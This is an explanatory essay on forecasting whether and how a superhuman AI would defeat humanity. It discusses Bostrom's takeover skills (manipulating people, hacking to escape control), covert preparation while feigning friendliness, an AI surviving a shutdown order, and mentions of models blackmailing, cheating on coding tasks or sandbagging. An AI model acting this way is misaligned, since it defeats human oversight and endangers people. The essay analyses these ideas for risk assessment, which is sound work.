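# General and specific forecasts of how a superhuman AI would gain the upper hand

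## What is being forecast, and by whom

People who write about the dangers of artificial intelligence make two sorts of prediction about a conflict between humanity and a machine far more capable than any person. An outcome forecast is a prediction only of who would gain the advantage, such as "a superhuman AI would win." A route forecast also includes the particular means, for instance that the AI would talk its operators into giving it internet access and then design a weapon nobody could counter.

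Anyone who accepts a route forecast has to accept the outcome forecast at least as firmly, since every future in which the AI wins by A and then B is a future in which it wins. But a forecaster can be confident of the outcome without being confident of any particular route, and much of the disagreement starts there. Suppose a forecaster gives 5 per cent to victory by persuasion and another 5 per cent to victory by a new weapon, counting no case twice. She must then give the outcome at least 10 per cent. If she gives it 95 per cent, critics ask where the other 85 points come from, which must be either routes she has not named or an argument about the contest as a whole that does not depend on routes.

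Both sorts of forecast describe what would happen if an AI tried to gain the upper hand, and leave aside whether it would try. Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded the charity evaluator GiveWell, states this condition in *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, a post on his blog Cold Takes. He asks readers to suppose that "for some weird reason" humans keep building AI systems that coordinate to overthrow them, and then considers what would happen.

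### What counts as gaining the advantage

Karnofsky means defeat literally: "we could all be killed, enslaved or forcibly contained." He does not count a public that AI has subtly manipulated or left less informed as defeated. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, whose book *Superintelligence* (2014) supplied much of the field's vocabulary, wrote of a "decisive strategic advantage", a lead in technology and other resources large enough for complete world domination. Govind Pimpale, in *Evaluating Decisive Strategic Advantage*, found this definition too broad for judging cases and proposed a more precise test. An actor has a decisive strategic advantage if it could, alone, stop everyone else from developing stronger technology while continuing to develop its own, and would plausibly be willing to do so.

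Some cases meet one definition but not another. An AI that destroyed both civilisation and itself in one attack would have defeated humanity by Karnofsky's standard, but would never have held a decisive strategic advantage in Bostrom's sense. Conversely, Pimpale gives the example of an enforceable treaty that pooled AI development in one international project and strongly punished countries that defected, which would give the project's leaders a decisive advantage without explicit violence.

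The definitions are all close to how Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, describes winning in *Book Review* (2025): the AI achieves its goals "without humans stopping it from doing so". An AI has then gained the advantage when the rest of the world, acting together, can no longer prevent it from achieving its goals. This does not imply that anybody dies. Extinction is a further claim about what the AI wants and does next. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in Berkeley, make that claim in the title of their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*.

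### Superhuman at what, and by how much

The word "superhuman" is vague unless it comes with a task and a margin over human performance. AlphaGo, Google DeepMind's Go program, is superhuman at Go but cannot do anything else. Definitions of superhuman AI vary widely in how capable a system must be to qualify.

Karnofsky assumes the least about the AIs' abilities. He supposes they only match a skilled person working remotely from a computer, and his argument relies on their number. Training such a system would take far more computing power than running it, so he estimates that the hardware used for training could then run several hundred million copies for about a year each. That is over a thousand times the workforce of Google or Intel, and roughly 5 to 10 per cent of the world's working-age population.

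AI Futures (2025), the forecasting group behind the *AI 2027* scenario, defines two further levels. A "top-human-expert-dominating AI" is at least as good as the top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. A superintelligence is twice as far above the best humans as the best humans are above the median professional. Yudkowsky and Soares define superintelligence as a mind much more capable than any human at almost every kind of prediction and "steering" (bringing about a chosen result) where there is room to improve much on human performance.

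Genewein, Franklin and colleagues define superintelligence more strictly still in *From AGI to ASI* (2026). It must reliably outperform tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who spend ten years on a single problem with the technology of 2010, and it must finish in a tenth of the time or less. Bostrom's standard for a "superpower" is the strictest. According to *Superintelligence 8* (2014), Katja Grace's reading guide to his book, an AI has a superpower only if its ability substantially exceeds the combined capabilities of the rest of civilisation.

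The forecast that "a superhuman AI would win" can be a bold conjecture or close to a truism, depending on how capable the system is assumed to be. If it can out-plan, out-hack and out-invent everyone else on Earth put together, its victory nearly follows from the description, and the interesting question is whether anybody will build it. If it is only as good as the best human experts, the forecast is a substantial claim about how contests work. A forecaster who argues for the near-truism and then applies the conclusion to the next generation of AI models is making a different claim, which the argument doesn't support.

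A large advantage in ability may also give less power than it seems to. Bostrom points out that a comparatively small increase in brain size and complexity gave humans great physical power over other animals. The computer scientist Ernest Davis, whom Grace quotes, replied that the much larger increase before humans appeared had no such effect. He suggested that a supercomputer might be to a person as an elephant is to a mouse, and elephants do not rule mice. This possibility shows how little one case of intelligence leading to dominance can establish about the next. Genewein and colleagues think AI is unlikely to stop near the human level, but they also caution that a superintelligence would not be omnipotent, and they decline to assume that it could reshape matter at will with nanobots.

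### From Campbell's letter to easy calls

An early claim that nobody can describe what a superhuman mind would do came from John Campbell, editor of the magazine *Analog*. In 1966 *Analog* published "Bookworm, Run!" by the American science fiction writer Vernor Vinge, about a chimpanzee that surgeons and a computer link have raised to human-level intelligence. The obvious sequel would have followed the first human to receive the same treatment. Vinge later recalled, in a passage that Arbital's *Vingean uncertainty* reproduces, that when he once tried something similar, Campbell rejected it with the words "Sorry—you can't write this story. Neither can anyone else." Vinge came to think that every writer meets this obstacle when imagining an intelligence greater than their own. He wrote that when such minds exist, extrapolation will break down and the world will pass "beyond our understanding".

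Campbell's remark is about the route an AI would take, since a story needs scenes made up of choices that the author is not clever enough to invent. Arbital, an online reference work on AI alignment, turns this into Vinge's principle, which holds that you cannot predict exactly what a smarter agent will do in a field, or you would be as good at it yourself. But the Arbital entry disagrees with Vinge about what follows, and expressly rejects the idea that people can know nothing about minds smarter than theirs. It describes a state of "Vingean uncertainty", in which one becomes less sure of a stronger agent's actions and surer of the result, as when a chess engine beats you with moves you did not foresee. Campbell's letter is a reason to doubt forecasts of the route, but it does not support confidence about the result, which needs separate reasons.

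Some of those reasons came from the idea that the gap in ability could become very large. In 1965 the statistician I. J. Good had argued that an ultraintelligent machine would be better than people at designing still more intelligent machines, so that the cycle could leave humans far behind. Bostrom built on this in 2014, and he also broke the vague notion of a powerful mind into parts. Grace's guide gives the six "superpowers" he thought most useful to an AI seeking control:

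| Skill | What it would be for |
|---|---|
| Intelligence amplification | Raising the AI's own intelligence |
| Strategizing | Reaching distant goals and overcoming opposition |
| Social manipulation | Escaping human control, winning support, encouraging the conduct it wants |
| Hacking | Stealing computing hardware, money and infrastructure; escaping control |
| Technology research | Creating military force, surveillance or space transport |
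| Economic productivity | Earning money to spend on a takeover |

A list like this falls between the two kinds of forecast, because it covers the kinds of means an AI would have but not which of them it would use. An AI need not start with all six, since a system good enough at AI research might build itself the social skills it lacked. Bostrom also sketched a sequence in which the AI improves itself, prepares covertly while pretending to be friendly, and then acts openly. This is a route forecast in outline, and most later scenarios follow the same general sequence.

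Yudkowsky and Soares gave the best-known statement of the confident half of Vingean uncertainty, the prediction of the outcome. Their book's introduction, titled *Hard Calls and Easy Calls*, sorts predictions by difficulty. Nobody can predict a lottery's numbers or track the molecules of an ice cube in a glass of hot water, but it is an easy call that your ticket will lose and the cube will melt. They apply this distinction to a war with a superintelligence. Lincoln Quirk's largely sympathetic review, *Is It Cringe To Believe AI Will Kill Us All?*, quotes them as saying that it is "a very easy call" that a superintelligence could defeat humanity, but "a hard call" to predict its exact angle of attack. Their best guess is weird technology that people did not think possible, and they compare humanity's position to that of the Aztecs facing guns.

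Whether a forecast is an "easy call" depends on how much confidence it deserves, not on whether it predicts an outcome or a route. Many outcome forecasts are hard calls, such as the winner of a match between equal teams. Some easy calls concern conduct. Quirk collected every use of the phrase in the book, including the claim that a forecaster in 1975 could have known that future chess programs would not throw away their queens. Leaving out the steps therefore does not make a forecast easy. The lottery and ice cube forecasts are easy because the rules of the draw and the physics of heat already establish that almost every path leads to the same outcome. Critics dispute whether anything comparable is known about a conflict with an AI.

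Easy calls sometimes fail, too. Quirk's collection includes the 1972 prediction that Vesna Vulović would die when the plane she was on crashed. She lived, and Yudkowsky and Soares tell her story near the end of their book as a reason for hope.

### Why persuasion and technology

The companion page to Yudkowsky and Soares's sixth chapter, *We'd Lose*, lists the questions the chapter addresses, including how an AI can threaten anyone "when it's stuck inside a computer". Any forecast of a specific route to the upper hand has to answer this. The AI has no hands, and it runs on servers in buildings where people can cut the power. Karnofsky concedes that the threat of shutdown would make things harder for a hostile population of AIs. In his scenarios they therefore need property of their own, where they can run machines that nobody will switch off, before their intentions become obvious.

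Such a system could gain power in the physical world through either persuasion or technology. An AI that can persuade, pay or blackmail people can get them to rent a warehouse or staff a laboratory, because they already have hands, bank accounts and legal standing. New technology could let it do things that existing people and machines cannot, above all build a weapon that defeats armies. The two also work together, since the AI needs people to build the first copy of whatever it designs. Karnofsky summarizes the standard case for AI victory as manipulating humans and creating overpowering technology.

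Of the other skills Bostrom lists, hacking comes closest to being a third route to the upper hand. It gives an AI control of whatever machines people have already connected to a network, which may include power grids and weapons. Earning money mostly helps an AI make wider use of its other skills. Pimpale's list of routes that might suffice on their own is more specific. Its eight entries include drone swarms, chemical and biological weapons, cyberweapons, nanotechnology and social engineering. The last entry, "unknown unknowns", is a forecast of the outcome rather than a route to it.

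AI Frontiers' *Summary of "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"* (2025) repeats the book's example of Truth Terminal, a language model with an account on X. The model asked its followers for money to hire a server and came to hold more than $50 million in cryptocurrency, a value Mowshowitz calls nominal. The episode shows that an AI can attract funds from strangers who enjoy giving them, but it is weak evidence of how people would respond if they had been warned or had something to lose.

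### The dispute

The argument is about whether anyone can have good grounds for forecasting an outcome when nobody can describe the route to it and, if so, whether the forecast that a superhuman AI would defeat humanity has such grounds.

Yudkowsky and Soares answer yes to both with great confidence. Mowshowitz agrees that one can know a superintelligence would win without outlining how, though he would add "probably" before "dies" in the book's title. Quirk also accepts that a superintelligence could defeat humanity, but he questions whether it would decide to. Jakub Kraus, writing in Lawfare (2025), lists whether a misaligned AI would succeed as one of three questions that the book leaves open and perhaps cannot settle.

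The sharpest hostile reply came from Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025), the founders of Mechanize, a company that works on automating labour. In *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, they accuse Yudkowsky and Soares of holding a theory that makes no testable predictions about present systems and fits whatever happens. They mainly dispute the claim that AIs will have alien motives, so their criticism needs some adapting before it applies to whether an AI would defeat humans.

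In *The missing half of AI futurism debates* (2026), researchers at Epoch AI, an institute that studies trends in AI, complain instead that forecasters have thought hard about how capable AIs may become but very little about how difficult particular technologies are to build. They want people to pick a technology, state their assumptions about the AI, and estimate the time and resources the AI would need to build it. That would turn at least part of the outcome forecast back into claims an engineer can check.

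## Write the forecast down so that it can fail

No event could disprove the forecast "a superhuman AI would win" as it stands. If an AI tried to take control and lost, a believer could say it hadn't been superhuman enough. If no AI ever tried, the believer could keep waiting. Forecasters can fix this by writing down the forecast's terms before anyone knows the result.

It helps to know what type of claim a forecast makes. *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions* (Armstrong, Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh, 2014) counts as a prediction any statement that constrains what a person expects to see, and sorts predictions about AI into four types. A timeline gives a date for a milestone, such as a machine passing the Turing test by 2000. A scenario is a conditional claim, such as that mass unemployment will follow if someone builds a human-level AI that is cheap to copy. A plan is a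 claim that some method would succeed, such as that scanning a brain and simulating the scan would produce an AI. Issues and metastatements are claims about the whole field, including claims that AI is impossible.

"A superhuman AI would win if it tried" is a scenario. "AI will take over by 2040" is a timeline, and people often argue about the scenario while quoting a probability for the timeline. The two are related like this:

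P(takeover by 2040) = P(such an AI exists by then) × P(it tries, given that it exists) × P(it wins, given that it tries)

One forecaster might put the three factors at 60, 30 and 90 per cent, and another at 90, 90 and 20 per cent. Both arrive at 16.2 per cent, even though the first thinks the AI would nearly always win and the second thinks humans usually would. Only the last factor bears on whether a superhuman AI would gain the upper hand.

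### The terms

Before anyone can score a forecast of this kind, it needs to specify the agent and its level of skill, the agent's starting resources, the opponent, the result that counts as winning, and the time allowed. It also needs to give a probability and list the observations, short of the final result, that would raise or lower that probability.

The skill entry is the hardest to fill in. Somebody has to measure the AI's ability before the contest, with a separate test. Otherwise "superhuman" comes to mean "whatever wins" and the forecast is true by definition. Resources matter because Karnofsky's several hundred million copies are a different adversary from a single model on one rented server, even if every copy has the same skill. The forecast has to name the opponent because it could be a public that suspects nothing or a government with a year's warning. It needs a deadline because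 "an AI will win eventually" can't be proven false on any particular day. It needs early observations because, if it predicts human extinction and comes true, nobody will be left to confirm it.

It is also wise to have someone other than the forecaster score the forecast. Armstrong and colleagues had volunteers assess the predictions that the inventor Ray Kurzweil made in *The Age of Spiritual Machines*. The predictions turned out surprisingly well, but Kurzweil's own assessment was very inaccurate.

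### A worked example

The claim that a superhuman AI would gain power by persuading people is a forecast about the route, so it can fail even if the AI wins by some other method. Here is one way to make the forecast scorable, using illustrative numbers.

| Entry | Scorable version |
|---|---|
| Agent and skill | All copies of one model. In blind trials held beforehand, it changes the decisions of twice as many listeners as the best of fifty professional negotiators and campaigners, given equal time |
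| Resources | Text and voice contact with anyone in the country, $10 million, and its developer's servers. No hacking and no new weapons |
| Opponent | One national government, which knows that the AI is seeking control and can cut its power |
| Winning | The AI is still running and pursuing its own aims 90 days after the government orders a shutdown, or a panel of foreign judges finds that the cabinet is taking its instructions |
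| Time allowed | Two years from the start of the attempt |
| Probability | 30 per cent, given that an AI with this skill tries |
| Earlier observations | Whether the AI can talk the staff of a volunteer company into handing over a password within three months, after the company has warned them |

The forecast needs a panel of judges because surviving a shutdown order is too narrow a definition of winning. A really good persuader would talk the cabinet out of ever giving the order, and under that definition its greatest success would count as a failure. The judges must have no contact with the AI. Confining the contest to one country makes the claim much weaker than a forecast of world domination, but it leaves people elsewhere who can check the result.

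The 30 per cent is conditional on an AI having the stated skill, so it doesn't depend on when such skill arrives. Nor does it depend on forecasts like that of OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, that superhuman persuasion would come well before superhuman general intelligence. If no AI with the stated skill ever tries, the forecast is not scored as right or wrong.

The last row of the table lets a forecaster learn something before any coup happens. Suppose she thinks an AI that could beat the government would get the password in 80 per cent of trials, and an AI that couldn't would still get it in 40 per cent. Starting from 30 per cent, she should move up to about 46 per cent if the AI gets the password and down to 12.5 per cent if it doesn't. The AI has a 52 per cent chance of getting it. The average of the two later probabilities, weighted by how likely each result is, always equals the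 starting probability, here 30 per cent. A forecaster who would raise her probability if the AI succeeded but leave it unchanged if the AI failed has therefore made an arithmetic mistake.

Rewording a claim this way usually weakens it. Armstrong and colleagues give the example of Bruce Edmonds, who argued from a mathematical result that no intelligence can outperform all others in every circumstance, which seems to rule out advanced AI. Reworded as a prediction about what people will observe, his claim allows an algorithm that beats every human in any situation a human would ever meet, so it rules out almost nothing. Armstrong and colleagues add that the original author may reject the reworded prediction, and they warn against the old debating trick of exaggerating an opponent's claim while narrowing one's own. Yudkowsky and Soares would no doubt object to the table above, since they don't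 think a superintelligence would confine itself to talking. That's a fair complaint about the resources entry, and they could answer it by filling in their own entry.

### The charge that nobody can test it

Clearer wording would not be enough for Barnett and colleagues, who ask Yudkowsky and Soares for a theory that makes testable predictions about the AI systems that come before superintelligence. They agree that it would be unreasonable to demand a hostile superintelligence as evidence, but they call a theory that makes no such predictions "functionally unfalsifiable". They add that Yudkowsky and Soares foresaw neither language models nor how easy it would be to make them behave in a friendly manner.

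Nearly all of this concerns what AIs will want. Yudkowsky and Soares list incidents that they take as signs of alien drives, including a model that resorted to blackmail, another that cheated on coding tasks and a chatbot that turned antisemitic. Barnett and colleagues reply that these are all recognisably human vices. They compare suspicion of a well-behaved AI to suspicion of a colleague who brings home-made cookies to the office. The cookies might be part of a plot to poison everyone, but that is implausible without specific evidence.

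The cookie argument does not transfer well to the claim about winning. Good behaviour is compatible with good and bad motives alike, so it is weak evidence about either. Ability is easier to observe: an AI that loses a negotiation, or can't find its way into a protected network, has given some evidence about what it can do. (An AI might lose on purpose to hide its strength. A forecaster who appeals to that possibility every time an AI fails has run straight back into the objection.)

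Barnett and colleagues concede a version of the outcome forecast. To argue that AI developers would have time to correct mistakes, they imagine people genetically engineering their descendants to be smarter over many generations, until the enhanced humans "could defeat all the unenhanced humans easily". But they dispute that there is a sharp line between an AI too weak to resist control and an AI that would certainly succeed. They point to Microsoft, which nobody could simply switch off but which couldn't conquer the world, and expect AIs to pass through the same intermediate stage.

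The demand for predictions about this middle ground is the part of their objection that does carry over. If greater ability reliably lets an agent overcome opponents with more people and money, then moderately superhuman AIs should already win moderately unequal contests, and a forecaster should be able to predict which ones. Yudkowsky and Soares could decline to make such predictions by arguing that victory comes only past some threshold. They would then have to say roughly where it lies, because otherwise any AI's failure could be explained by saying it was below the threshold.

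In a paragraph-by-paragraph reply to the Mechanize essay, the LessWrong commenter S.K. addressed its observation that people rarely catch AIs plotting to kill everyone. S.K. answered that no existing model could live independently of humans or take over, so a model would gain nothing by destroying humanity. Both sides should therefore expect weak systems not to try. This is a sound reply about motives. It also shows how little we can learn from today's good behaviour about who would win, because without an attempt there is no outcome to observe.

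#### Testable against what?

Other defenders of the pessimistic view reply that a theory is falsifiable only relative to a rival. Two forecasters might both expect AIs to become better than people at nearly everything, but disagree about whether such an AI would defeat humanity if it tried. They would predict the same benchmark results, so nothing they observed before a conflict would favour either view. If the pessimist's forecast is untestable for that reason, so is the optimist's. But both are making risky predictions relative to someone who believes that AIs will never match human experts.

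The symmetry is real but depends on how the claims are worded. The pessimist's claim that some day an AI will defeat humanity can't fail by any particular date, whereas the optimist's claim that no AI ever will fails on the day one does. But if the pessimist claims that any AI with a given level of skill and resources would win if it tried, that claim fails as soon as one such AI tries and loses. People who complain that the forecast is unfalsifiable usually have the open-ended version in mind, while its defenders usually mean the conditional one. The conditional version is better to argue about, and a forecaster can choose to write it.

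Even for the conditional version, the clearest test is to build the AI and see what happens. That test could kill everyone, so it can't help people decide whether to build the AI. A safer test requires the two forecasters to disagree about something before the conflict, and they may. Someone who thinks humanity would hold out presumably has a reason, perhaps that institutions which expect manipulation are hard to manipulate, or that new weapons take years of physical testing. Each of those reasons has consequences that people can check on weaker systems.

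#### Hard to check and probably true

A claim can be true even if it is hard to check. If nobody can test "the AI would win", nobody can test "the AI would lose" either, so the difficulty can't be evidence against both. But it should limit how confident anyone is, because someone who knew enough to be 99 per cent sure of the final result could normally predict some of the events leading up to it. An astronomer who predicts that an asteroid will hit the Earth can also say where in the sky it will be next month. If she could predict only the impact, people would want to know why she was so certain.

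Some dangers come with little warning, so a lack of earlier predictions about them is unsurprising. But the forecaster then has little evidence too, which is a reason to lower the probability towards the middle. This weakens the case of Yudkowsky and Soares, who call the result an easy call, far more than that of someone who puts the chance of disaster at one in five. S.K. argues that a 20 per cent chance of genocide would be reason enough not to build a superintelligence, even if the other 80 per cent were utopia. Anyone who accepts this can grant the whole point about falsifiability and still oppose building one.

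### Forecasts that people did write down

A few forecasts made in arguments about AI have had stakes and terms attached. In 1968 David Levy, an International Master at chess, bet a group of AI researchers, including John McCarthy, one of the field's founders, that no computer would beat him by 1978. Kenneth Regan (2017) puts the stake at $1,000 in *Chess and Informatics*. In 1978 Levy won a match against the program Chess 4.7 but lost a game, which Regan records as the first a computer had won against a master.

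The bet had a named agent, a named opponent, an unambiguous result and a deadline, and it produced a clear loser. But the result would have badly misled anyone who took it as evidence about the long-term prospects of chess programs. Ten years later the program Deep Thought beat Bent Larsen, a former candidate for the world championship, in a tournament game, and in 1997 Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, by 3.5 to 2.5. McCarthy lost because he was wrong about the date, though he was right about the direction of progress.

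#### The mathematics olympiad

Yudkowsky and Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher who expects more gradual progress than Yudkowsky, spent part of November 2021 looking for something to disagree about in public. They settled on whether an AI could reach the gold standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad in any year up to 2025, provided it was built before that year's contest. The Olympiad gives school pupils six hard problems over two days, and about 8 per cent of contestants win gold. Christiano put the chance at 8 per cent and Yudkowsky at 16 per cent or more, as Christiano recorded in *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer* (2022). Christiano also gave a 4 per cent chance to an AI solving the hardest problem, identified by a rule fixed in advance.

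The terms had to be spelled out in detail, even for an exam with official marking. Christiano later set out, on the page of the Manifold prediction market *Will an AI get gold on any International Math Olympiad*, how he would judge the result. The AI had to finish each day's problems within 4.5 hours and would get no partial credit. Its makers could not adjust it after seeing the problems, or run a hundred versions and report the best. If they translated a problem into formal language, the translation could not make it easier for a human contestant. These terms still left the deadline unsettled, because Yudkowsky had at one point spoken of the capability existing by the end of 2025 and Christiano was betting on the contest in July.

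In July 2025 Google DeepMind and OpenAI both announced gold-medal scores. Luong and Lockhart (2025), in *Advanced version of Gemini with Deep Think officially achieves gold-medal standard*, reported that DeepMind's model solved five of the six problems within the time limit, for 35 points out of 42, and that the olympiad's coordinators marked its solutions. Christiano confirmed the result and the market resolved to yes. Neither company's model solved problem 6, the hardest that year under Christiano's rule, so his forecast about the hardest problem was correct.

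Christiano had said beforehand that when an event happens, each forecaster should earn credit in proportion to the probability he gave it. Yudkowsky's 16 per cent therefore earned twice the credit of Christiano's 8 per cent, a difference of one bit. If no AI had won gold, the ratio would have been 92 to 84 in Christiano's favour, or about an eighth of a bit. When two low probabilities differ by a factor of two, the test is lopsided and fairly weak. Traders did better than either man, though soon after the market opened one of them pushed the price from 58 per cent down to 40, thinking the trade was a bargain.

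The gold medal was evidence of AI's skill and when it arrived, but the evidence of skill was not especially clear. Epoch AI's *We didn’t learn much from the IMO* (2025) argued that the five problems the models solved happened to be no harder than ones AI systems could already do, while the sixth was much harder than anything a system had solved. With different problems, the same models could easily have won a different medal. Christiano had written in 2022 that a gold would raise his probability of transformative AI by 2040 from 25 to perhaps 40 per cent, and of a very rapid takeoff from 30 to 50 per cent. But he thought the bet mostly tested his intuition about a field he had never worked in, and had little bearing on "deep facts about intelligence".

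He was not the only one to guess too low. Alexander Wei of OpenAI, whose announcement of its gold score appears in *OpenAI claims IMO gold medal*, recalled forecasting in 2021 that AI would score 30 per cent by July 2025 on MATH, a much easier set of competition problems. He had thought everyone else too optimistic. Yudkowsky also guessed too low, and in 2016 lost a multi-thousand-dollar bet that AlphaGo would not beat the Go champion Lee Sedol. McCarthy guessed too high. Armstrong and colleagues similarly found that forecasts of the date of human-level AI showed no sign of converging, and that experts' forecasts did not visibly differ from everyone else's.

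#### Ten dollars against a thousand

The oldest bet on whether a superintelligent AI would end the world began in the comments on Yudkowsky's post *Disjunctions, Antipredictions, Etc* (2008). A commenter called Unknown predicted that someone would design a superintelligent AI without paying any attention to "Friendliness" (Yudkowsky's word for building an AI that is safe and benevolent), and that the world would not end. Yudkowsky offered to take $10 immediately and pay $1,000, adjusted for inflation, if both predictions came true. Unknown paid the $10.

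Another commenter then asked how long the world had to survive and what would count as such an AI. Unknown suggested a week, since Yudkowsky seemed to think that was enough for a takeover, and an AI "clearly more intelligent than any human being". Yudkowsky confirmed that the $10 had arrived and that the bet was on, but didn't comment on either suggestion. LessWrong's *Bets registry* lists the bet under "Bets decided eventually", with Unknown's original sentence and the stakes but no time limit or definition of superintelligence.

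Of the seven entries on the list, the wager is missing the agent's level of skill, its resources and a deadline. The condition about Friendliness may be the worst flaw. A company that employs a single safety researcher has paid some attention to Friendliness, so the wager wouldn't cover an AI that its makers tried and failed to make safe, which is the case Yudkowsky worries about most today.

We can also infer less from the odds than it seems about how confident Yudkowsky is that an AI built with no thought for safety would end the world. Leaving interest aside, he breaks even if he thinks there is a 1 per cent chance that someone builds such an AI and the world survives it. If he were sure that someone would build one, he would need to be 99 per cent confident that it would end the world to break even. If he thought there was only a 10 per cent chance that someone would build one, he would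 need to be only 90 per cent confident.

Still, the wager partly answers the charge of unfalsifiability, because Yudkowsky named an observation that would prove him wrong and put money on it. An ordinary week after the arrival of an unfriendly superintelligence would test the inference from skill to victory, provided the AI had tried to win. However, nobody could safely run that test in advance.

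Yudkowsky took more care in a later bet with the economist Bryan Caplan (2017). Caplan paid Yudkowsky $100, and Yudkowsky owes him $200 in inflation-adjusted money if nonaligned AI has not ended the world by 1 January 2030. The terms define the end of the world strictly, and Caplan wins if there are still "biological humans running around on the surface of the Earth". But the bet covers the AI's arrival, its motives, its victory and human extinction all at once. If Caplan wins, nobody will be able to tell which part of the forecast was wrong, and the most likely explanation will be that no such AI existed in time.

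The price is also weak evidence of what Yudkowsky believed. Doubling money in thirteen years takes a real return of about 5.5 per cent a year, and Caplan described the bet as mainly a wager that interest rates would stay below that. At a real rate of 2 per cent, Yudkowsky breaks even if he gives the end of the world by 2030 about a 35 per cent chance. But he said in the comments that the bet did not necessarily reflect a strong view. He had noticed that Caplan always won his bets while he kept losing his own, and he hoped, at least half in jest, to put Caplan's luck to good use. *I bet Greg Colbourn 10 k€ that AI will not kill us* describes a later, larger bet of the same general kind between two other people.

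### The step from skill to victory

None of the forecasts scored so far tested whether superior ability would defeat humans who resist. The question hardly arises in chess, where a player's strength is defined by wins under rules that give both sides the same pieces, and the olympiad has no opponent. The two wagers about the end of the world are still open, and Caplan's can be settled without an AI ever trying to defeat humanity.

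Christiano and Yudkowsky looked for a better test than the olympiad. They searched for events that Yudkowsky considered very unlikely, so that he too could make a surprising prediction, but Christiano reported that they couldn't find "any clean disagreements that would resolve before the end of days". Yudkowsky named three things that he thought more likely on Christiano's view than on his own: ordinary good programmers earning $10 million a year, $10 trillion spent on training one AI model, and the world economy doubling within four years before the end. Christiano was happy to bet on fast growth but saw that the bet might pay out only when the end was already in sight. These disagreements are about how gradually AI will transform the economy, so even someone who was right about all three could be wrong about who would win a fight.

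A question on Manifold, *If most of the economy becomes automated without us all dying*, comes closer by specifying when it applies: advanced AI systems must come to earn a larger share of world output than human workers do, and some humans must still be alive within 24 months after that. This outcome would count heavily against the view that everybody will die soon after smarter-than-human AI arrives. But it again wouldn't distinguish AIs that couldn't win from AIs that never tried, because obedient machines could do most of the world's work without providing evidence either way.

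Getting evidence about the last step alone requires instructing an AI to attempt it against people who are doing their best to stop it, with the AI's skill measured beforehand and the stakes small enough to survive. The password trial in the worked example is one such test. It would need repeating with stronger AIs and better-prepared defenders, because a forecaster wants to know how the success rate changes as each side improves.

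## Ask what justifies forecasting a result without the steps

Until somebody runs enough trials of that kind, people confident that a superhuman AI would win need another reason to think they can predict the outcome of a contest without predicting the steps. Yudkowsky offered one in *Belief in Intelligence* (2008), an essay about what it means to believe that somebody is good at chess.

Yudkowsky imagines Garry Kasparov playing Mr. G, a lesser grandmaster who is not in the running for world champion. Yudkowsky is too weak a player to tell the two apart by their moves. To predict what either man will play next, he can only look for the best move he can find himself, so he makes the same prediction for both. His belief that Kasparov is the better player still has content, because it leads him to expect the game to end in a position that counts as a win for Kasparov. That prediction is extremely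 vague, since vastly many positions fit it, but vastly many others would prove him wrong. The probability he puts on a Kasparov win reflects how much better he thinks Kasparov is. Someone who puts it at 75 per cent disagrees with someone who puts it at 40 per cent, even if neither can predict a single move.

In the essay's other example, a friend drives Yudkowsky to the airport through a city he doesn't know. At each crossing, he can't tell whether the friend will turn left, turn right or go straight on. Twenty crossings allow about 3.5 billion sequences of turns, so he has almost no chance of guessing the right one. Yet he is sure enough of arriving that he got into the car with a flight to catch. He would be just as sure if the friend lived across town and every turn were different.

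People normally predict things in other ways. Astronomers start from where the planets are now and work forward. Sometimes a short cut lets us skip the steps. If a coin shows heads and turns over once a minute, we know it will show heads after a hundred minutes without picturing each turn, but the same rule also tells us what it shows at any minute in between. The passenger can predict the end of his journey but none of the steps, and he doesn't need to know where he is starting from. He does need to know that his friend wants him to catch the flight, can plan a route and knows the city.

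The philosopher Daniel Dennett described a contest that helps explain why this works, in a passage that Lancaster University's *The intentional stance* reproduces. A Martian who can calculate the motion of every particle competes with an Earthling. Both hear Mrs Gardner answer the telephone. Somebody she calls "dear" is coming home within the hour with the boss, and she asks him to pick up some wine. Both contestants predict that a car will arrive with two people and a bottle. To predict this, the Martian has to calculate, among much else, that the driver will brake at a crossing five miles away and avoid a collision. The Earthling never finds out about the other car and doesn't need to, because a driver who wants to get home will brake for whatever is in the way.

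### Why the moves stay out of reach

The programmers of Deep Blue, the IBM chess computer that beat Kasparov, were in much the same position as the passenger. Arbital points out that they knew the program would try to win and understood how it chose between moves, but they could not predict its moves because they had made it a better player than themselves.

Chess shows why Vinge's principle holds. If you could predict Deep Blue's move in every position, you could play those moves yourself and win as often as it does. You don't win as often, so your predictions must be wrong in enough positions to account for the difference. In *Unpredictability of AI*, Yampolskiy (2019) counts unpredictability among the impossibility results of AI safety.

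You can still predict a good deal despite the proof. For example, Deep Blue will not let you checkmate it next move if it can avoid it. The proof also assumes that you are working unaided, since, as a commenter on Arbital's *Vinge's Principle* pointed out, anybody could work through Deep Blue's program with pencil and paper and get its exact moves. But Deep Blue examined about 200 million positions a second, so a person working through one position a second would need more than six years to reproduce one second of its thinking. The principle doesn't apply to noughts and crosses, where people already play perfectly and nothing can play better.

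In *Intentional Systems*, Dennett (1971) advised anyone facing a chess computer to work out the most rational move and expect the machine to make it. He warned that this would fail if the machine had a design flaw or was better than its opponent at finding good moves. The second failure doesn't matter if you are only forecasting the result, as Vingean uncertainty would lead you to expect.

Vinge's principle alone cannot justify that bet, because being unpredictable doesn't prove skill. Arbital's *Cognitive uncontainability* gives the example of a program that searches options people seldom consider. The program may constantly surprise people and still be worse than they are at the task. Most anecdotes about AI systems doing unexpected things can be read this way.

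### Two opponents who look the same

To separate skill from unpredictability, Arbital describes an imaginary opponent named RandomBlue. Before each of Deep Blue's moves, you write down a probability for every legal move. RandomBlue picks its move at random according to your probabilities, so if you gave a knight move 30 per cent, it makes that move 30 per cent of the time. You therefore have the same expectations about the next move whichever machine you are playing.

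You would still expect to lose to Deep Blue and beat RandomBlue. RandomBlue has only your chess knowledge and uses it less well, because you always play the best move you can see and it does so only sometimes. Suppose that in each position you assign a total probability of 2 per cent to moves that look terrible to you, in case Deep Blue has found something you missed. RandomBlue will then play at least one of these moves in about 55 per cent of forty-move games, without any analysis to support it.

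Two forecasts can agree about every move and still disagree about the result, as a simpler game shows. In each of five rounds, an agent faces three doors, A, B and C. Each door is equally likely to be the winner, and you can't tell which one is. An informed agent sees the winning door and opens it. A random agent opens each door with probability one in three.

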